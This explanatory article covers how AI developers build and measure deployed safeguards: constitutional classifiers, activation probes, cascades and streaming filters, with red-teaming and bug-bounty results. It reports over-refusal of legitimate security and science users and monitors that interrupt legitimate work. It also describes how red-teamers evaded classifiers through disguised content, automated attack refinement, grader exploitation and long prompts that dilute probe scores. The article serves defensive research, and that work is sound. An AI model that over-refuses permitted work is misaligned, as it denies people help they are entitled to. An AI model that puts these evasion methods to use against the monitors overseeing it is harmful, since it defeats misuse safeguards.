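# Turning AI safety research into deployed safeguards: how classifiers, probes and reasoning-based training reach products and work together

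## What a safety layer is and how it is judged

Large language models are programs that respond to written requests by generating text and, increasingly, by carrying out tasks on a computer. The companies that offer them to the public, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have to keep them from fulfilling some requests, such as those for help with a chemical or biological weapon or with breaking into someone else's network. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Developers therefore add further safeguards around the model.

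A safety layer is a single safeguard in an AI product that can prevent or limit a harmful result by itself. The guarded model is the main model, which answers the user. Defense in depth means using several layers so that one can fail without the whole system failing. It helps more when the layers miss different requests.

### One request, from training to account review

A user might paste in some server code and ask how an attacker could exploit a flaw in it. The request could come from the engineer who has to fix the flaw or from someone who means to exploit it. Such a request is dual-use, meaning it could serve legitimate work or serious harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cyber misuse partly because harmful prompts in that area closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones.

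The first layer is built during training, when the developer rewards the guarded model for refusing some requests and helping with others. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer. A developer can train such a model to use that text to recall and reason about a safety specification, the written rules for what the model should and should not do.

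A classifier then checks the prompt. It is a separate model that reads a prompt, an answer or both and scores how likely they are to break a rule. The developer sets a threshold, and the product acts on anything that scores above it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job, and several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm.

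While the guarded model works on the request, a probe can run. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which the software normally throws away. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

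p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model already computes x, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe reading the whole depth of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for one pass through a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

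Classifiers often form a cascade, in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built has two thresholds. It lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if its score is above the upper one, and sends it to a full language model if its score falls between them.

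A classifier can also check the model's answer. Most chat products stream the answer, showing each piece of text as the model produces it, so the classifier has to run alongside and stop the stream when its score crosses the threshold. Some of these classifiers read only the answer. Anthropic's newer ones also read the prompt, because an answer in disguised language can look harmless without the question.

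When a request is flagged, Anthropic can add instructions behind the scenes to steer the answer, and it stops the answer altogether only in a narrow set of cases. With Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, the company uses a fallback that sends flagged requests to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of refusing them. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as capable but without the same level of biological capability.

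If the guarded model works as an agent with a browser or a terminal, the harm may come from its actions rather than its text, so limits on tools become a safety layer. Before launching a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the feature could increase spam, and built in a way to disable it for accounts that show signs of misuse. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model itself. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), these include monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. The monitoring system can pause or end a task, and OpenAI concedes that it may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

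The last layer acts after the conversation is over. A single question about a code flaw is weak evidence of misuse, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries account by account, which can reveal conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. Anthropic may then warn the account holder or close the account. A trusted access programme also applies looser safeguards to vetted users, such as security engineers, than to the public.

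OpenAI describes a similar stack against cyber abuse, with fewer stages: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats.

### Tied layers and movable layers

Developers have to train refusals and probes again for each new model. A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one network, and a successor model arranges its activations differently. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production version monitors Sonnet 4.5 and reads that model's activations.

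An external classifier reads only text, so a developer can move it from one model to another. The same team compared a classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 with an older system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and argued that the difference between the two models hardly mattered because the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Some companies publish or sell such classifiers as guard models, which other developers can place around their own models. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) sort safeguards by where they act. They describe external filters as modular and easy to update, but limited by fixed lists of harm categories and finite labelled data.

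The choice between an external classifier and a probe depends partly on cost, because an external classifier needs its own computation for every exchange it checks. It also depends on access, because a customer who uses a model only through an API cannot read its activations, and so can use an external classifier but not a probe.

### What a product demands that a test set does not

Research results are usually scores on fixed data, but a safeguard must also be practical to use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method of generating a classifier's training data from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. According to the paper, a usable safeguard must be robust, add little cost and delay, let responses stream as they are generated, rarely block legitimate users, and adapt as threats change.

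Delay is the easiest of these to measure. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on a single graphics card, separate classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters take 50–90 milliseconds per check, while a probe that shares the guarded model's computation takes about 4. Computing cost grows with traffic, which Anthropic describes as trillions of tokens. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second model as capable as the first to monitor every interaction could double that cost.

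Streaming creates a subtler problem because the training labels describe a whole exchange, while the classifier has to judge an unfinished one. A harmless answer may open with the same paragraph as a dangerous one. Text the user has already read can't be withdrawn, but one stray high score can cut off a good answer. Designers deal with stray scores by requiring high scores to persist. In most of its tests, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) counts a response as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training.

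A safety layer also depends on the software around its classifier. Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. One report appeared at first to show a universal jailbreak, a method that works across most questions in a forbidden field. It actually resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

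A safety layer that does well on short conversations can fail on long ones. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts largely fixed the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

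The type of traffic also changes. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors of prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions placed in the text that a model reads, and found that the best detector depended on the type of data. They also warn that a detector can score well on a benchmark by ranking attacks above harmless prompts on average, yet still leave many attacks below the strict threshold that a product needs.

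A developer may begin with a shadow deployment, running the safeguard on live traffic and recording its outputs without acting on them. When the guarded model changes, the developer needs to retrain the layers tied to it and test the whole system again.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful. The filter blocks 99 of them and about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

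| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the layer flags or blocks | 5,000 of 9,999,900 (0.05%) |
| False negative rate | Share of harmful requests that the layer misses | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Refusal rate | Share of all traffic blocked or refused, rightly or wrongly | 5,099 of 10,000,000 (0.051%) |
| Precision | Share of blocks that are right | 99 of 5,099 (1.9%) |

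With π for the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), r for the share of those that the filter catches, and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is very small, precision is close to πr/f. Raising r from 99% to 100% stops one more harmful request and barely changes precision, while cutting f to a tenth of its value stops 4,500 fewer harmless requests and raises precision to about 17%.

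A filter's precision therefore depends on how common harm is in the traffic it screens. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two pools of data in which targets were the great majority. On a third pool, where targets made up 10.5%, it was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula had predicted. Developers seldom know the base rate of harm in their traffic accurately, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In that paper's example with more common attacks, where 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack, a defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of benign interactions has a precision of 47.4%.

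Whether 2% precision is tolerable depends on how much harm a wrong block does and how much a right one prevents. Annoying five thousand users may be justified to stop 99 serious attempts at a weapon, but not to stop 99 rude jokes. At that precision, though, a single flag is weak grounds for closing an account, and gentler responses such as a fallback or a second check seem much more sensible.

This arithmetic is why the false positive rate often determines whether a layer ships. Nearly everyone who meets the filter is harmless, so nearly all the effects users notice are errors. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing thresholds. On a jailbreak test set in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the guard model Granite-Guardian caught 95.2% of attacks but also flagged 64.5% of the harmless prompts. DeBERTa,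 another text classifier in the same comparison, erred the other way and missed 39% of attacks.

An average false-positive rate doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. The probe that Kramár's team selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions and 11.5% of legitimate multi-turn security conversations. A security engineer could therefore find a product nearly useless even if its overall refusal rate looked negligible.

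### Why figures from different developers rarely compare

The false positive rate for one probe at one threshold ranged from 0.7% to 11.5%, depending on the test set. The rate also depends on what a developer counts as a false positive. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and says separately that a deliberately wide safety margin will continue to block some benign requests. A developer that counted those benign requests as false positives would report a higher rate for the same behavior.

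Published refusal rates measure different things. The 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues report is an increase over the refusals the model already made. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% as the share of all queries their later system would have refused, while Anthropic's announcement of the same system calls it the rate "on harmless queries". These are different quantities, though they are nearly equal when harmful queries are rare, as the example above shows.

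The percentage given for computing overhead, the extra computation a safeguard adds, depends on the baseline. The 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers is relative to running the guarded model. The later paper's 3.5% is relative to the previous classifier system, and the "roughly 1%" in the announcement assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same filter adds a larger percentage to a guarded model that uses little compute than to one that uses a lot.

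Red-teaming results are the hardest to compare because they depend on the attackers as well as the defense. Unlike a false negative rate, they can account for attackers who may try again after failing. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. Studies also define success differently. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and they found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Kramár and colleagues counted a single rewritten prompt as a success if it got past the monitor and drew an answer at least as harmful as that of a model without safety training. Their best automated attacker succeeded 26% of the time. Because of these differences, the two results can't establish which system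 is stronger.

Even within one company, the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. Cunningham's team also ran its own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that baseline, the drop is a little under a third.

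## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to production

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The version that ran on live traffic in December 2025 would have refused 0.05%. The two versions guarded different models, so the figures aren't an exact measure of progress, but the prototype was clearly far from ready for use in a product.

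### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues published a constitution about chemical weapons. It forbids help with obtaining or producing certain restricted chemicals but allows help with school laboratory work, the chemistry of cooking and water purification. It also counts crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, as harmless, because the classifier has a narrow purpose and other safeguards have to handle those crimes.

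A helpful-only model, trained to answer anything regardless of harm, writes prompts for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors and fine-tunes a language model on all the examples. To cover a new danger, a developer edits the list and reruns the process.

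When the team added training data generated from the allowed half of the list, robustness rose by over 40%. Developers set the threshold by how many harmless requests the classifier flags, so a classifier that can tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a stricter threshold.

The 2025 design had two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole prompt and gave one verdict. The output classifier read the answer as it streamed and gave a score at every token. The team trained it to predict from each unfinished answer whether the finished one would be harmful. The prediction at token t was

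p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_s), taken over all tokens s up to t

where z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, σ turns a raw score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. At the start each token's own score counts, which keeps training stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts. That matches the product, where one score above the threshold stops the answer for good.

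A streaming filter can also stop an answer too late. The team cut off blocked answers where the classifier would have stopped them, and found that 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts had already produced something harmful.

### The prototype and its revision

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness and accepted the refusals that resulted. They fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws), they invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. Each tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000.

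The paper's figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming is the low end of an estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team warns that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' self-reports.

An automated grader compared each answer with those of an unguarded model, and an answer passed if it earned at least half as many points. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the team required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. However, participants needed only half the detail to get paid, so they had little reason to aim for more. The best reports mostly exploited the grader instead of beating the classifiers, which is a good sign for the classifiers but also makes the grader a rough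 measure.

To measure how much each layer protected the model, the team replayed a sample of the attack prompts against different setups. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a helpful-only model and about 14% on a model with ordinary safety training. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers, at least against attacks written with classifiers in mind.

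The paper also explains why partial answers are less alarming than they sound. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an attacker with an unguarded model succeeds at each with probability 0.95. Suppose the guarded model gives full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, and half the detail cuts the chance of success to 0.5. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The attacker's overall chance falls from 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). The team's own simulation gives a reduction of about five orders of magnitude.

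This is meant only as an illustration. Real attackers can notice a mistake and ask again, and the steps aren't independent. With five hard steps instead of fifty, the reduction would be less than threefold. Still, it shows why the project focuses on universal jailbreaks, which would give an attacker reliable answers at every step.

The prototype refused 44% of traffic, which made it useless as a product. For the revision, the team fine-tuned the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly enlarged the harmless list, and reset the thresholds. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

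The 23.7% computing overhead is an estimate based on token counts and Anthropic's list prices. In a sample of real traffic, the average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. The input classifier therefore processed about 97% of the tokens, and the overhead would differ for a product with short prompts and long answers.

People who ask about chemistry are again refused more often than the average user. The revised classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On chemistry-related conversations from real users, they blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers cost more to run, but they made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers have too little chemistry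 knowledge.

### The public demonstration

The revised classifiers had faced only automated attacks. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions. Anthropic later offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

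The system held for the first five days, but over the last two, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. In all, 339 people took part, spending an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four who succeeded each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours of active work. So the jailbreaks were real, but they didn't instantly remove the model's safeguards.

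Two features of the contest helped the attackers. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real weapon-maker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have retrained them after the first success. However, the later production classifiers may have been easier to beat than those in the demonstration, because they were smaller and Anthropic wanted them to produce fewer false positives.

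### First use in Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, announced on May 22, 2025, was the first product with these classifiers, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in the company's own policy. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule that out and wanted practice with them before the need was certain.

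According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The constitution now had three classes of use instead of two, with a middle class for requests that might be legitimate but relate to the threat. Anthropic also said that the protections did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

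Anthropic used other measures alongside the classifiers. Slower, more accurate classifiers checked conversations afterwards. Outside firms watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a standing bug bounty paid people who reported them. A trusted access programme exempted some vetted organizations from part of the blocking.

Before release, Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, and they blocked 99.7%. They also blocked 98.3% of the attacks that had succeeded in the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. Both tests used known attacks, so they don't show how well the classifiers block new ones.

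Anthropic's answer was to retrain the classifier quickly. It split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming by date, had a language model write variations on the older half, and retrained the classifier on those. Attack success on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, although deploying the new classifier could take days. Retraining also raised false positives on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. If a developer patches often without adding harmless examples, the classifier's refusal rate could slowly rise back toward the prototype's.

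In the same report, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on 10–20% of days or fewer. This forecast was a judgement, not based on measurement. Anthropic planned for someone to break the filter sometimes, and relied on noticing and repairing the damage.

### What the government testers added

Anthropic also gave its classifiers to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI says such work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers improve their security.

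The testers had far more access than a member of the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists pre-release prototypes, models with and without protection, internal documents on known weaknesses, and live classifier scores. The scores are a big advantage because they show whether the last change to a failed prompt brought it closer to succeeding, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that it failed.

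Most of the weaknesses found across all this testing involved disguising harmful content so that a classifier checking only the prompt or only the answer did not detect it. Anthropic patched some of them individually. After AISI and CAISI found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. AISI and CAISI also built software that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

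All this comes from Anthropic's own account, which doesn't give hours, number of attempts or success rates, so nobody can compare it with the bounty results. It does show that well-equipped testers could find universal jailbreaks of classifiers that the public had great difficulty breaking. Testing by well-equipped people seems to me more relevant for a safeguard against weapons of mass destruction, because the attackers who matter most may also be patient and skilled.

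### A classifier that reads prompt and answer together

Cunningham and colleagues described the redesign in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Attackers who disguise their requests get worse answers, because a model performs worse at a task when it also has to decode the request and encode its answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two results worried the team because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

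The team first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces it, always in the context of the prompt. The team didn't have to train a new classifier, because the existing input classifier worked well for this.

Red-teamers found two serious weaknesses (the paper's "high-risk vulnerabilities") in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier did, after 100 hours. However, a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts, and the safeguards cost 50% more to run.

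### What a cascade costs

The second change was a cascade of two exchange classifiers, the larger of them fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Let c₁ be the cost of checking one exchange with the first stage, c₂ the cost with the second, and e the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e · c₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, this gives C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

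The formula also shows that any large further saving has to come from the small classifier, which uses most of the compute because it runs on everything. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, total compute would fall by only 23%, and making the large classifier more efficient could not save more than that.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, mostly because the newer second-stage classifier and its software already used about three times less. Cascading accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts (1 / 0.433). Rounding in the inputs may explain the difference.

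### A probe as the first stage

A linear probe takes almost no compute to run, so it is an obvious candidate for the stage that checks all traffic, but it is hard to train one to judge unfinished answers.

The team made two changes to the basic probe. The first smooths the scores. If z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, the smoothed score is the average over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

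A window of M = 16 worked best. In production, the team instead uses an exponential moving average, which gives older scores gradually less weight, because it requires storing only one number.

The second change is to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Each token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all tokens s

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

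The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is close to zero when the prediction is close to the label and grows as the prediction moves toward the wrong label. τ controls how much more weight high scores get, and the team set it to 1.

Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns dangerous. With equal weights, training would pull the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the paragraph, because the same text appears under both labels. With the weights above, if the probe scores the opening at −4 and the dangerous part at +4, a token in the opening has about 1/3,000 (e⁻⁸) of the weight of a token in the dangerous part, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost no penalty. But in a harmless exchange, a false alarm at +4 carries a very large weight and a large penalty.

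The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. The probe did better than the small external classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how the probe handles very long prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers developed other probe designs for that problem.

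### Why a probe and a classifier err differently

Averaging two detectors' scores reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If both have errors of the same variance s², with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is s²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and leaves it unchanged when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

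Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the red-teaming data, the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while averaging those of the two external classifiers helped only a little.

The main reason is likely that the detectors read different inputs. It can't be training data, because the probe was trained on the same kind of examples. Both external classifiers are language models that have to infer the meaning from the text, so a disguise that fools one is likely to fool the other. The probe reads the activations of the guarded model, which has to interpret the disguised request to answer it. If the meaning shows up in those activations, the probe can detect it even when the text looks innocent.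 The external classifier, in turn, isn't affected by whatever makes the guarded model's activations misleading.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its output. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. The correlation comes from attacks aimed at other systems, and attackers who know about the probe may look for prompts that defeat both detectors.

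In the final system, the probe screens everything, and when its score passes a threshold the Haiku-based classifier gives a second score. The verdict depends on a weighted sum:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives +3, which by itself would mean a 95% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −4. The weighted sum is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, a probability of about 46%. A strongly negative classifier score can thus outweigh a high probe score, and the reverse is also possible. Each detector's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary, so a 55% weight doesn't give the probe 55% of the influence. In the team's earlier tests, equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones, so the exact split probably matters little.

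### The shadow deployment and the four systems compared

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, the team ran the system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those would have ended in a refusal, so a probe with many false alarms can still be used in a product.

With a probe that uses almost no compute, the formula gives C = 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This 7.9-fold reduction is close to the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. On their test data, they found a 100-fold reduction compared with running the Haiku-based classifier on everything. At the escalation rate of real traffic, the reduction against the same baseline is about 18-fold.

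| System | Guarded model | Computing overhead (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe with classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

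The main argument for the last system is that it uses less compute. It uses 40 times less than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four, and 3.5% as much as the older design, a saving of about 29-fold. Part of the saving comes from newer models and better software, which would have reduced the compute needed for any of these designs. Even so, the improvement is very large.

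The last system does worse on refusals than the two before it. It would refuse about 5,000 of every 10 million requests, while the two-stage cascade would refuse about 3,600. The difference may be due to the traffic and the choice of threshold as much as the design.

The evidence for the robustness ranking is much weaker. Cunningham's team calls the last system the most robust of the four, with 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts against 0.009 for the cascade. But the lower rate reflects just one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. If the last system were as weak as the cascade, that many attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The data therefore can't establish a difference in robustness between these two systems, or between either of them and the exchange classifier.

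The evidence that the redesign as a whole helped is stronger. The three newer systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, while the older design had 13 in 695,000. If all four were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. But this calculation treats attempts as independent, and they aren't, since one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

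The test conditions changed as well. For the two later systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the newer systems may be better than the rates suggest. The guarded models also differed. The team thinks this matters little, and the replayed attacks of 2025 support that view, at least for external classifiers. The support is weaker for the last system because its probe uses the guarded model's activations.

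Discovery times don't establish the ranking either. The team points out that the first weakness in the last system took longest to find, at 30 hours. That figure comes from a single discovery, while the older design's is the shortest of 13, and the shortest of many times tends to be lower than one picked at random.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak should be read with the same care. For the cascade, the paper reports that no single attack in the bounty got the model to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. That standard is harder for attackers to meet than the half-detail standard used for the exchange classifier. A footnote adds that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The claim is stronger for the last system, because no attack got answers to all eight questions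 even at half the detail. But it rests on an estimated 1,736 hours of work in the bounty, and the paper reports no comparable expert attack on that system. Anthropic later used classifiers of this kind in the launch of Claude Fable 5, where outsiders could test them again.

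## Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built its probes for Gemini to detect cyber misuse. These probes have to distinguish harmful requests from a constant flow of harmless ones that look much like them. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, detects requests for help with weapons, a subject few users ever ask about.

### Why cyber misuse is hard to detect

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, points out that abilities that help people find and patch flaws faster could also make attacks easier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity among four fields where the company thinks future models are most likely to pose severe risks.

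Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. These include questions about how a famous data breach happened, requests to check code for flaws, and exercises from training sites. Ordinary programming requests, which are even more common, also somewhat resemble attacks.

The probes read only the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast mid-sized model, not its answers, so they have to classify a request before it is clear whether the model will give harmful help.

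### From one vector per token to one score

Gemini computes a list of activations, x_j, for each token j of the prompt. The team takes these from a layer halfway through the model. The simplest design scores each token with a linear probe and averages the scores over all n tokens:

s = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · x_n) / n

The other designs first pass each x_j through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which produces a shorter list, y_j. The dot product of y_j and a learned vector v is the token's score, r_j = v · y_j. These designs differ mainly in how they combine the token scores.

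An attention probe takes a weighted average. A second learned vector, q, determines how much each token counts:

s = Σ a_j r_j, where a_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_i)

The probe uses several such pairs of vectors, called heads, in parallel and adds up their results. When a new token arrives, the probe can update each head's average without reprocessing the prompt. If β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far, the new average is the old average plus β times the difference between the new token's score and the old average. Each head needs to store only two numbers.

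MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, drops the averaging. Each head takes the highest token score anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maxima.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise between the two. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt, takes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest:

s = max over t of (Σ a_j r_j / Σ a_j), with both sums over the 10 tokens ending at t

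The team selected this design, with 10 heads, for its further experiments.

### Why long prompts broke the simpler probes

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. To test the probes on prompts this long, the team placed a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The averaging probe missed 99.13% of these attacks, while the selected probe missed 3.03%.

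Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens, each scoring +10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (200 − 180) / 200 = +0.1, just on the harmful side of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens with the same passage, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. With a rolling window of 10 tokens, the highest average is +10 in both prompts.

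Attention offers limited help on long prompts. For the 20 harmful tokens to receive half of all the attention, each needs 9 times the weight of an ordinary token in the short prompt and about 45,000 times in the long one. Training on short prompts does not require a probe to learn such extreme differences. The paper's text describes the problem as too many alarms on long prompts, but in its results the attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts.

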